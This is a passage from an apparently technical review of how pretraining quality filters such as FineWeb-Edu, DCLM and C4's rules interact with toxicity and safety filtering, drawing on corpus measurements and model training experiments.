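The change suggests that the filter removed many dating pages. Some of them may have been sexual, but an advertisement for a Christian dating site is not toxic by most definitions. The analysis is therefore weak evidence about whether the filter removes sexual content, and it provides no evidence about hate speech.

Penedo and colleagues also measured how well models trained on each corpus predicted text from many different sources. One group of sources was the "manosphere", a set of online men's communities, several of them known for misogyny. If the educational filter had removed this kind of text especially thoroughly, the FineWeb-Edu model should have had particular trouble predicting it. These are some of the perplexities (lower is better):

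| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 12.7 | 15.6 | 23% |
| Common Crawl pages in Dolma | 14.5 | 18.3 | 26% |
| Incel forum | 18.3 | 20.8 | 14% |
| "Men going their own way" forum | 24.9 | 29.7 | 19% |
| Pick-up artist forum | 25.1 | 33.3 | 32% |
| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | 95% |
| Tweets, African American-aligned English | 246.9 | 575.1 | 133% |

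The FineWeb-Edu model was worse at predicting all nine manosphere sources, as well as text from 4chan and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. But it was also worse at predicting ordinary web pages, by a similar amount. The median increase for the manosphere sources was 19%, compared with 23% for C4. The increase was 12% for the crawled pages in another corpus, RedPajama, whose makers had filtered those pages for resemblance to Wikipedia.

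Perplexity increased by far the most on tweets, especially those in African American English. This is consistent with the filter removing informal writing of every kind, and doesn't show that it removed misogynist forums more than other informal text. Perplexity is only a rough guide to a corpus's contents, because a model can learn to predict a forum's grammar and small talk from other websites. Researchers would have to run a toxicity detector on both corpora to measure the toxic share of each.

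### A Portuguese corpus with both scores

A pool is even more informative when every page has both a toxicity score and an educational score, including the pages that a filter would discard. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) describe ClassiCC-PT, a corpus with both scores that contains 116 million documents from three Common Crawl snapshots. They translated FineWeb-Edu's prompt into Portuguese, had GPT-4o rate 120,000 pages with it, and trained a classifier on the ratings. They then built two more classifiers in the same way, one for science and technology and one for toxicity.

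The toxicity prompt also adds up points, but here a higher score is worse. Mild hints of offensive content, such as bad language, earn one point. The fifth point is for explicit pornography, hate speech and the promotion of extremism. GPT-4o's ratings of random pages were distributed as follows:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 94% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
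| Educational value | 52% | 24% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 1% |

With a cut-off of 3 for both scores, about 3% of pages are toxic and about 10% are educational, which is close to the proportions in FineWeb. But the paper has no table of toxicity against educational value, and these totals don't show how many of the toxic pages an educational-value filter would keep, which could be anywhere from none to all.

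Almeida and colleagues have released the corpus with all three classifiers' scores for every document, so anyone could produce the missing table. If toxicity and educational value were unrelated, about 0.3% of the documents, or 350,000, would score 3 or more on both. If only 35,000 did, the filter would keep about 1% of toxic documents, compared with about 10% of all documents. Random error would hardly matter with counts this large.

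Classifier errors would matter more. Almeida and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.77 for the educational classifier and 0.78 for the toxicity classifier, but these are probably averages over pages above and below the cut-off. The original FineWeb-Edu classifier's results on Portuguese pages suggest this. Its precision was 0.45 and its recall 0.50, exactly the averages a classifier would get by putting every page below 3 if 90% of the pages belonged there.

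If the toxicity classifier's 0.78 is the same kind of average, and it classifies nearly all harmless pages correctly, its F1 score for toxic pages alone is a little below 0.6. Many of its flags would then be wrong. If 40% are false alarms and the educational filter keeps those pages at the usual rate of 10%, the filter would appear to keep at least 4% of toxic pages even if it kept none. Researchers would need to read a few hundred of the documents that scored high for both toxicity and educational value before they could trust the count.

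The failed test on Portuguese pages also suggests that an English educational filter may not work on other languages. If the filter gives almost every page a low score, it will remove most toxic text only because it removes nearly everything.

### Safety labels and Nemotron-CC's quality tiers

In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score hides too much about a page. They trained small language models to label each page on 18 properties, including educational value and content safety. Educational value has five levels, from none to high. The safety levels are safe, mild concerns, not safe for work (explicit sex or graphic violence), harmful and illegal.

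Under the instructions for the safety label, context and intent matter, so a medical or educational discussion of a sensitive subject can count as safe. If the models follow these instructions, they should make fewer mistakes than word lists do with news reports and health advice. The educational label depends on features such as learning goals, examples and exercises, and its instructions don't mention harm.

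Idahl and colleagues used the labels to audit Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus whose developers combined several classifiers to sort English web pages into five quality tiers. They labelled 10,000 documents from each tier. Documents in higher tiers were better written and more informative on average, but the "high" tier still contained documents that were mostly marketing, said little or were incomplete. A document can therefore score well overall and still have a serious fault. Toxicity is plausibly sometimes one of those faults, but the published discussion of the audit names only the three problems above and doesn't mention safety. Safety labels for the same 50,000 documents would be enough to show whether the top tier had, say, half as much unsafe text as the bottom one.

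Pages in the top tier may face fewer checks. According to Idahl and colleagues, the Nemotron-CC team found that the usual rules removed 18% of high-quality tokens, and that models did better when high-quality documents were exempt from them. When developers make such exceptions, a harmful page with a high score isn't checked even for length and repetition.

### A cross-table from three billion labels

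Idahl and colleagues have released labels for just over three billion documents. Each record has a safety level and an educational level, so researchers could count the documents in all 25 combinations and work out how many unsafe documents any educational cut-off would keep. The most useful part is probably the 1.6 billion documents from FineWeb-2, a web corpus whose labelled portion covers German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish. The largest propella-1 model rated only 0.6% of the 496 million German documents, or about three million, as high in educational value. A filter as lenient as FineWeb-Edu's would also have to accept some documents rated "moderate".

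The labels are less useful for English. The release doesn't include the English FineWeb, and its only English web pages are 156 million documents from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Researchers could use the labels to estimate how much unsafe text is in that part, but they would have no discarded documents for comparison.

The way the model produces its labels could also exaggerate the relationship. It writes all 18 in a single pass, with educational value before safety, so the educational-value label can influence the safety label. If the model tends to label anything resembling a lesson as safe, the table will show too few pages that are both educational and harmful. Running a separate safety detector on a sample of the same pages would help reveal this.

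The accuracy of the safety label is uncertain too. The largest model had an overall agreement score of 0.78 on 3,000 test documents, but this score is an average over 17 properties and measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, rather than with people. The training data may also have few examples of the worst text, because some of the commercial models that supplied the labels refused to process problematic documents. The researchers labelled a small number of these by hand.

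*It's All Training* (2026) used propella-1 labels to compare whole corpora. Wikipedia text scored as high on safety as the paper's own synthetic corpus but lower on reasoning, while cleaned web text had the opposite pattern. These averages don't show whether the more educational pages within a corpus are safer. Wikipedia's editors could make it both safer and more educational than the web, even if safety and educational value were unrelated among ordinary web pages.

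### When safety is part of the quality score

Some developers include safety in the quality filter. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 500,000 documents and trained a small model to produce nine scores, one of them for safety. A document gets a safety score of 0 if it involves serious problems such as pornography, gambling, drugs or violence, and 1 if its main content is safe, even if it contains a few unsafe phrases. The filter discards a document that scores too low on any of writing, coherence, completeness or safety.

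This guarantees an overlap between discarded documents and those the model considers unsafe. Suppose that 4% of documents are unsafe and that the three writing-related scores discard 30% of documents regardless of safety:

| | Without the safety score | With the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| All documents discarded | 30% | 32.8% |
| Unsafe documents discarded | 30% | 100% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.29 |

The filter now removes much more unsafe text, but only because it includes a safety filter. Someone who measured only the combined filter might conclude that badly written text tends to be unsafe, although the two are unrelated in this example. Li and colleagues have nine separate scores, so they could avoid this mistake by leaving out the safety score, applying the other three, and counting the unsafe documents that remain. Most discarded documents failed because of bad writing, but unsafe documents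 could still fail unusually often even if they are a small minority of the failures.

The effect of a safety score depends on how developers combine it with other scores. Idahl and colleagues mention DataMan (2025), a system with 14 quality criteria that its developers applied to 447 billion tokens. If a developer averaged 14 criteria scored from 1 to 5, including safety, a page with the worst safety score and the best score on everything else would average 4.7 and rank above a harmless page that scored 4 on every criterion. CuraWeb's rule would remove the unsafe page regardless of its other scores.

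CuraWeb's safety score is not used in the later sampling step. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues added up each document's scores for knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning, then sampled documents with high totals more often. If the safety score missed a clear, detailed guide to a crime, this step could make the guide more common in the final corpus.

An educational score can also include a safety criterion. Under CuraWeb's instructions, a document gets the lowest educational score if it has nothing to do with education or if "inappropriate or promotional content" dominates it. A correlation between toxicity and this score would therefore partly reflect the instructions. FineWeb-Edu's prompt has no such clause, so the same correlation might not hold there.

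## Which kinds of harmful text are discarded and which are kept

Any single figure for the overlap between toxic and low-quality text is an average over very different material. Suppose that 40,000 of a million pages are toxic, of which 32,000 are pornographic spam and 8,000 are racist essays. A filter that keeps 10% of all pages, including 1% of the spam and 15% of the essays, would keep 3.8% of the toxic pages and reduce the toxic share of the corpus from 4% to about 1.5%. But the essays would grow from 0.8% to 1.2% of the corpus and make up most of the remaining toxic pages.

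### Subject, quality and toxicity across 90 crawls

Parmar and colleagues found that adult pages and online communities are high in toxicity and low in quality, while "sensitive subjects", mostly news, are high in both. The paper presents these results as rankings and charts, which don't give a retention rate for any subject.

Part of the overlap for adult pages comes from the team's definition of quality. Annotators rated 25,000 web pages as high, medium or low quality, and a classifier learned from their ratings. The instructions mainly cover grammar, coherence and useful content, but they also define any page with pornographic, profane or toxic text as "de facto low quality", so annotators had to rate even a well-written erotic story low.

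The classifier's quality ratings closely matched those of a perplexity model, which had no such rule. This suggests that the classifier's scores mostly reflect the writing. But adult pages are a small part of the crawl, so overall agreement could be high even if the rule had determined the rating of every adult page.

If annotators had considered these news articles on sensitive subjects toxic, the same rule would have required them to rate the articles low, and the quality classifier should have learned to do the same. Its high scores therefore suggest that most of the articles are not toxic by the annotators' standard and that the toxicity classifier flagged them because of their subject. The toxicity classifier was trained on 320,000 examples from two Jigsaw comment datasets. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective API's on 50,000 crawled documents, so it probably shares many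 of that tool's mistakes.

### How two filters change the mix of topics

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports percentages for web pages sorted into 24 topics, such as politics, and separately into 24 formats, such as news article. A large Llama model labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. The corpus had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated.

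They ranked this corpus once with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and once with DCLM's, each time keeping the top-scoring documents until they had 30 billion tokens. Each filter kept about 15% of the text, which makes the two easy to compare. The number in brackets is each category's share after filtering divided by its share before, so a category with a value of 2 was kept at twice the overall rate.

| Topic or format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
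|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0% (0.0) | 1.3% (1.2) |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% (0.7) | 3.3% (1.1) |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% (0.7) | 3.9% (0.4) |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% (2.1) | 11.0% (1.7) |
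| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% (0.7) | 5.4% (2.9) |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% (0.2) | 1.4% (0.6) |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed almost all adult text, so for this kind of content it works nearly as well as a safety filter would. Adult text's share of the remaining text rounds to 0.0%, which means the filter kept less than 1% of adult text while keeping 15% of all text. The published FineWeb-Edu kept 8.7% of its pool, so it is probably at least as strict.

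DCLM's classifier kept about 18% of adult text, slightly more than the share it kept of all text. This is surprising because its reference texts are AI-written answers and popular explanations, which rarely contain anything explicit. The earlier rules may have already removed most pages of pornographic keywords, leaving adult pages that were mostly readable prose.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier halved the share of comment sections, while DCLM's increased it by half, presumably because half of its reference texts come from a Reddit forum. A filter that developers choose for its benchmark results can therefore favour writing from online communities, which Parmar and colleagues' classifier rated as mostly low-quality.

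These figures measure subject and format, not toxicity. A page about crime may be a court report, and most comment threads are harmless. The table also doesn't show which pages a filter prefers within a category. To investigate this, Wettig and colleagues gave each category the same share that a quality filter had given it, but chose the pages within it at random. This achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark improvement, but only 35% of DCLM's.

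Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it keeps, while DCLM's depends more on which pages it keeps within each category. DCLM's classifier could keep many comment threads and still discard the abusive ones. Testing this would require running a toxicity detector on the kept and discarded pages in each category.

### Propaganda and pseudo-scholarly racism

Well-written propaganda, like other fluent prose, can easily pass a quality filter. In Mendu and colleagues' samples, ideological harm such as disinformation was more common in FineWeb than in raw Common Crawl. Both filters that Wettig and colleagues tested also raised the share of political text, though most political text is not propaganda.

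Whether the filters keep propaganda probably depends heavily on its format. Altemir Marinas and colleagues mention Pravda, a Moscow-based disinformation network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and flooded search results and web crawlers with pro-Kremlin material. If the filters kept these articles at the same rate as other news, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would keep about 11% of them and DCLM's about 6%, both below the overall rate of 15%. If they kept propaganda at the same rate as ordinary essays, the figures would be 31% and 25%.

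DCLM's classifier might therefore be more likely to keep the invented essay about newcomers from across the river than we would expect from the classifier's question-and-answer reference texts. However, Wettig and colleagues' essay category covers work by professional writers, and an amateur's essay might count as a personal blog. DCLM's classifier kept blogs at 1.1 times its overall rate, while FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept them at 0.7 times its overall rate.

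Quality filters may keep pseudo-scholarly racism, though this is inferred rather than measured. A tract that claims to prove one ethnic group inferior may resemble academic writing, with definitions, references and numbered sections. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the share of academic writing to 3.6 times its original value, and DCLM's raised it to 1.8 times. The criteria in FineWeb-Edu's prompt include whether a page coherently introduces key concepts, but none concerns accuracy. However, Llama may still have given such tracts low ratings because they are racist, and the small classifier may have learned to do the same.

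Some false claims pass a lenient educational filter. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for "vaccines cause autism" in part of a FineWeb-Edu dataset filtered with a cut-off of 2 instead of the usual 3. They print nine of the highest-ranked results, of which five reject the claim, two describe court cases and two appear to support it. One of the last two is headed "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism", and its writer promises data from peer-reviewed medical papers.

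Two results out of nine can't be used to estimate how common such pages are, because the search engine ranked pages by how well their wording matched the query. The search also didn't cover pages the filter had discarded, so the filter could have made this kind of misinformation rarer or more common. The second page cites sources and presents evidence, so a classifier that looks for educational text has little basis for telling it apart from a genuine research summary.

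### Explicit fiction

Fiction can contain graphic sex, slurs and violence in polished prose, and Longpre and colleagues found that books were both more profane and higher in predicted quality than the rest of the Pile. But the reference texts for their classifier included books, and those for DCLM's do not, so DCLM's classifier might score fiction lower.

Wettig and colleagues found that DCLM's classifier kept more than 40% of creative writing, nearly three times its overall rate. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 10%, below its overall rate. DCLM's AI-written reference texts may include stories that users requested, which would lead its classifier to score narrative prose higher.

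Most creative writing is not explicit, so these figures don't establish what happens to explicit stories. In Wettig and colleagues' scheme, an erotic story should have "adult" as its topic and "creative writing" as its format. DCLM's classifier keeps both categories at above-average rates, so it probably does the same with erotic stories. FineWeb-Edu's classifier must discard nearly all of them, because it discards nearly all adult text. The researchers have released the labelled corpus, so anyone could test this by scoring the pages that have both labels.

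It is harder to predict whether quality filters would keep violent fiction. War novels and crime stories are classified by subject, so most of this text would fall under history, crime or another category that includes a lot of ordinary writing.

### Technical text with dangerous uses

Some scientific text is useful both to legitimate researchers and to people who want to cause mass harm. It may contain no hostile words, so a toxicity detector trained on comments would probably not flag it. A quality filter may well give it a high score because it is precise and informative.

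In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology text of this kind from a deduplicated version of the DCLM dataset, which DCLM's quality classifier had most likely already filtered. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on relevant subjects, then flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of them.

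The share of dangerous text must be far lower than 8%. The word list includes "pathogen", which often appears in ordinary health news, and the researchers deliberately removed too much to miss less. They also trained a more precise classifier, partly on documents labelled by experts. In the smaller dataset used for the last phase of training, it cleared almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged. The rest were not necessarily dangerous either, because the classifier targeted "proxy" knowledge, which experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

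The trained models are better evidence that such knowledge survived quality filtering. A model trained without the biology filter scored 50% on a multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. Models trained with that filter had much less of this knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Some of the first model's knowledge may have come from extra scientific text in the last phase of training rather than from DCLM's web pages.

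O'Brien and colleagues didn't compare the corpus with the pages that the quality classifier discarded, so their results don't show whether it made dual-use biology text more common. Wettig and colleagues' figures suggest it did. If the classifiers score this text like other scientific text, DCLM's would double its share and FineWeb-Edu's would nearly quadruple it. Penedo and colleagues tried to stop the FineWeb-Edu classifier from favouring highly technical pages, but academic writing still became much more common after filtering.

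Other quality filters could have the opposite effect and remove some dangerous text, but only by removing technical text in general. The Google classifier that Longpre and colleagues tested gave low scores to academic writing and code, and C4's curly-bracket rule removes malicious code along with other code.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why this category might deserve its own filter. Filtering toxic text has had mixed results, and they suspect this is because rudeness is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. Scientific facts are specific and appear in few documents, so removing those documents can leave a model ignorant of them. If this hypothesis is correct, a dedicated filter is most useful for text that quality filters are particularly likely to keep.

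### Flagged sentences about well-known people

Stranisci and Hardmeier directly compared the retention rates of flagged and unflagged text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl and searched them for text mentioning people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They applied two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers to this text. They trained each quality classifier using GPT-3's method, on 50,000 reference texts from either Wikipedia or OpenWebText and 50,000 random web pages.

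| Reference texts | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | 1.06 |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | 1.26 |

Both classifiers kept flagged sentences more often than average, so filtering increased their share by about 6% with one classifier and 26% with the other. (The paper's text gives 93.5% for the Wikipedia classifier, which would make the increase 10%.) The conclusion that quality is not a proxy for safety is based on these figures.

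The conclusion may not apply to toxic web text in general, because every sentence in the comparison mentions someone well known enough to have a Wikidata entry. This excludes keyword spam and most insults between strangers, the kinds of toxic text that quality filters are most likely to remove.

Many of the flags are also doubtful. The most frequent matches for C4's word list included "dick", which must sometimes be a first name. The other list's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to". Both are common in biographies and history articles, which a classifier trained on Wikipedia would probably favour.

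C4's word list probably flagged more text than any of the toxicity classifiers did. It removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions of people, depending on the group, while each toxicity classifier removed less than 1%. The high retention rate for "harmful" sentences could therefore be largely due to harmless sentences that contain a listed word.

The toxicity classifiers also often flagged different sentences. Only 36% of the sentences flagged by Dolma's fastText classifier were also flagged by profanity-check, the classifier used on the Pile. Separate retention rates for each detector would show whether the result depends on the word lists. If quality classifiers also favoured the sentences that Perspective API scored above 0.8, the evidence that they keep toxic text would be much stronger.

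### Harmless text that both filters discard

Toxicity detectors and quality filters can also agree because both wrongly discard the same harmless text. C4's word list is a well-known example of toxicity filtering that makes this mistake. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list originally kept embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocompletions. It includes "sex", so it can remove sex education along with pornography, and it includes slurs that some people use among themselves without hostility.

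Dodge and colleagues studied the pages that the word-list rule removed from C4. They looked at what the pages were about, whether the pages mentioned minority identities, and whether the text was likely to be in non-white dialects of English. Stranisci and Hardmeier summarise the main finding as a link between C4's filtering and fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar concern about quality filters. It treats the selection of training text as a matter of language ideology, meaning beliefs about which ways of using language are better. For example, a classifier trained on Wikipedia makes an encyclopaedia's English the standard, even if nobody writes that rule down.

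Parmar and colleagues told annotators to give low ratings to ungrammatical or poorly capitalised text, and also to profane text. An informal post in a regional dialect could therefore be penalised twice, for grammar if the annotator expected standard English and for profanity if it contained a mild swear word. The toxicity detector might then flag the post for that same word.

The evidence that quality filters discard dialect is mostly indirect. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted tweets in African American English especially poorly. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also reduced the shares of comment sections and personal blogs, but DCLM's classifier increased both, so not all quality filters favor formal writing. These results don't show whether a filter treats dialect differently from other informal writing in the same format.

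For mentions of women, the two kinds of filter make opposite errors. Stranisci and Hardmeier divided the people in their samples by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
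| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Wikipedia quality classifier | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| OpenWebText quality classifier | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and profanity-check removed women's names at higher rates than men's, while both quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. Harmless sentences about women are therefore more likely to be flagged as toxic but kept as high-quality, which makes the overlap between toxicity and low quality look smaller than it is. Some of the flags may be correct, since the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

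The classifiers show no comparable pattern by origin. The Wikipedia classifier removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men, but the OpenWebText classifier did the reverse. These results are for famous people, and the classifiers could score pages by or about ordinary members of a minority quite differently.

When both filters do discard the same harmless text, the measured overlap increases. Suppose that a million pages include 20,000 toxic ones and 50,000 harmless pages in some dialect, and that a toxicity detector flags all the toxic pages and 20,000 of the dialect pages. A quality filter keeps 10% of all pages and 10% of the toxic ones, but only 2% of the dialect pages, whether or not the detector flagged them:

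| | Before the quality filter | After the quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Truly toxic share | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Dialect share | 5.0% | 1.0% |

The filter hasn't changed the toxic share. It seems to have removed a good deal of toxic text only because it removed text in the dialect. If the developers then also removed all flagged pages, the dialect share would fall further, to 0.6%.

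Spam that a detector wrongly flags has the same effect on the overlap, but developers want to remove spam anyway. Here the overlap comes from text they would probably prefer to keep.

### Evidence for each kind of content

In the table below, "measured" means that researchers compared a filter's output with its input for this kind of content or a close substitute, such as a topic label. "Inferred" means that the entry is based on argument or on results for related text, and "unknown" means that the evidence is too weak to support an answer. A filter keeps "favoured" content at a higher rate than other text, and "disfavoured" content at a lower rate.

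| Content | Rules | Perplexity filters | Reference-similarity classifiers | Educational-value classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic pages | Disfavoured if mostly keywords (inferred) | Strongly disfavoured if full of sexual words (measured) | Slightly favoured by DCLM (measured) | Almost all discarded (measured) |
| Explicit fiction | Favoured (inferred) | Favoured if well written (inferred) | Favoured (inferred) | Almost all discarded (inferred) |
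| Abusive comment threads | Disfavoured (inferred) | Slightly disfavoured (inferred) | Unknown | Disfavoured (inferred) |
| Propaganda and pseudo-scholarly racism | Favoured (inferred) | Favoured (inferred) | Favoured in essay form (inferred) | Unknown |
| Technical text with dangerous uses | Favoured, except for code (inferred) | Unknown | Favoured by DCLM, disfavoured by PaLM's classifier (inferred) | Favoured (inferred) |
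| Harmless news about violence | Favoured (inferred) | Favoured (inferred) | Disfavoured by DCLM (inferred) | Slightly disfavoured (inferred) |
| Harmless dialect | Unknown | Disfavoured (inferred) | Unknown | Disfavoured (inferred) |
| Mentions of well-known women | Unknown | Unknown | Favoured over mentions of men (measured) | Unknown |

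## What each filter does to the trained model

The most direct way to test whether quality filtering makes a model less toxic is to filter one corpus in several ways, train a model on each version and compare what the models write. Counting toxic pages can't fully answer the question, because a filter also changes the subjects and styles a model learns from and how often each page appears in training.

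### Two kinds of filter on the same corpus

Longpre and colleagues ran this test on C4 with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They scored quality with Google's PaLM classifier and toxicity with Perspective API, as in their corpus measurements. Every model trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens including repeats, so training with a stricter filter repeated the remaining pages more often.

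The researchers fine-tuned the models to answer questions and to recognise toxic text. To measure toxic generation, they had each model continue harmless and toxic prompts 25 times each, without fine-tuning. They counted the prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher. They also measured how often continuations were toxic when the prompt mentioned a gender, race or religion. The last column below averages the changes on these three tests, and lower is better. All changes are percentages relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

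| Text removed from C4 | Data left | Question answering | Toxicity recognition | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality scores | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Lowest quality scores | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Lowest quality scores | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Lowest quality scores | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Highest quality scores | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
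| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

Quality filtering made the models better at answering questions and mostly better at recognising toxic text, but none of them became less toxic. Stricter toxicity filtering steadily reduced both toxic generation and accuracy at these two tasks.

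Three of these versions kept between 73% and 76% of the data, so the amount kept can't explain the differences in their question-answering scores. Removing low-quality text raised the scores by 1.2%, while removing high-quality text lowered them by 3.1% and removing toxic text lowered them by 2.0%.

Even after toxicity filtering, the model produced a good deal of toxic output. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 41.8% to 30.0%. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, about 1.4% of single continuations would be toxic, down from 2.1%. These figures may also overstate the benefit, because Perspective was used both to filter the data and to score the output. Abuse that Perspective misses could remain in the training data and also go uncounted in the output.

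C4's word list discarded 21% of the data and lowered toxic generation by 25.6%. Filtering at a Perspective score of 0.7 lowered it nearly as much while discarding only 14%.

### Why quality filtering might increase toxicity

High-toxicity documents in C4 had better quality scores than low-toxicity ones, so the quality filter could have increased toxic generation by raising the toxic share of the corpus. If so, removing the best-scored text should have made the model less toxic, but it raised toxic generation by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single measure of quality can't explain these results.

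Both results would make sense if toxic text were concentrated in the middle of the quality range. Suppose that 10% of all documents are toxic, but only 5% of those in the best 27% and 5% of those in the worst 27%. Removing either group would raise the toxic share of the remaining documents to about 11.8%. This pattern would also fit the finding that high- and low-quality documents differ little in toxicity. A table of toxicity rates by quality score would show whether toxic text is concentrated in the middle.

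Chance may also account for part of the increase. The paper gives two sets of results for the model trained on all of C4. The model's rate of toxic continuations for prompts about identity is 3.4% in one set and 3.9% in the other. The quality-filtering results use the lower figure. With the baseline from the other set, the increases for all five quality-based versions shrink from 7–11% to about 3–6%.

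The increase on harmless prompts is more convincing. The baseline was 41.8% in both sets of results, and the five versions scored between 44.0% and 46.0%. For comparison, two reported scores for the unfiltered Pile model on these prompts differ by one percentage point, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained each model from a different random start.

The evidence that quality filtering makes a model more toxic is fairly weak. There is much stronger evidence that this filter doesn't substitute for a toxicity filter, because a reduction anywhere near 35% would have been hard to miss.

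However, the experiment may not predict the effect of current filters. Even the strictest quality filter kept 46% of the data, a much larger share than DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps. As with the corpus measurements, the PaLM classifier learned from books, and rules had already removed much of the spam from C4. Larger models might also respond differently.

### Removing whole sources

A filter can also affect toxicity by changing the mix of sources, even if it never looks for toxic text. Longpre and colleagues trained further models on the Pile, leaving out one group of sources at a time:

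| Source removed | Data left | Question answering | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 98% | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| Books | 93% | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 93% | −1.4 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 85% | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 81% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8 | −2.1 |

Removing books (7% of the data) affected toxic generation more than removing all the code and mathematics (19%). Removing code and mathematics hardly changed how toxic the model's output was, although if they contain almost no toxic text, removing them raises the toxic share of the remaining corpus by nearly a quarter. The toxic share of the whole corpus may therefore matter less than the toxic share of the text that resembles the prompts.

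This could also explain the C4 result, because a classifier that favours book-like pages may give a model more of the prose that makes it toxic. But the changes are only a few per cent, so some could be due to chance.

### Using toxicity labels to choose training data

Parmar and colleagues tested whether toxicity labels help developers choose data, but they measured only accuracy. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on 165 billion tokens from five crawls. They sorted the pages into buckets by label and gave each bucket a weight that set how often its pages were sampled during training. They tried this both with separate buckets for each crawl and with buckets shared across all five.

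| Label | Average accuracy, separate buckets | Average accuracy, shared buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 57.88 | 57.19 |
| Subject | 57.34 | 57.45 |
| Type of text | 56.69 | 57.31 |
| Toxicity | 53.62 | 54.99 |

The baseline without labels scored 56.81, so toxicity was the only label that clearly lowered accuracy. The models may have done worse because the weights gave them more toxic text, rather than because they avoided it. In the team's earlier tests on English, the best method was UniMax, which spreads the weight as evenly as it can across buckets while limiting repetition. If the team used UniMax here too, a small bucket of highly toxic pages would have received more than its natural share.

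Another experiment showed that selecting for low toxicity doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The experiment used DSIR, a method that selects crawled pages whose short word sequences occur about as often as in a target set. Average accuracy was 54.90 without selection, 55.35 with the usual target of Wikipedia and books, and 55.63 with a target of pages labelled both low in toxicity and high in quality.

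The advantage over the usual target is too small to mean much. In an earlier test, keeping 80%, 87.5% and 95% of pages gave averages of 54.55, 54.25 and 54.71, so an average can move by a few tenths for no clear reason. The researchers didn't test a target of high-quality pages alone, which would have shown whether the toxicity label added anything. It may have added little, since their annotators had to rate toxic text as low-quality.

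### Models trained only on safe text

*Safety Pretraining* tests whether models comply with harmful requests, rather than whether they produce abusive language. Its "raw" training data had already gone through quality filtering and consisted of FineWeb-Edu, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic educational text. Before any safety training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture gave harmful completions to 44% of the test prompts (its attack success rate). There was no matching model trained on ordinary FineWeb, so the educational filter may have lowered this rate somewhat, but it clearly didn't make the model safe.

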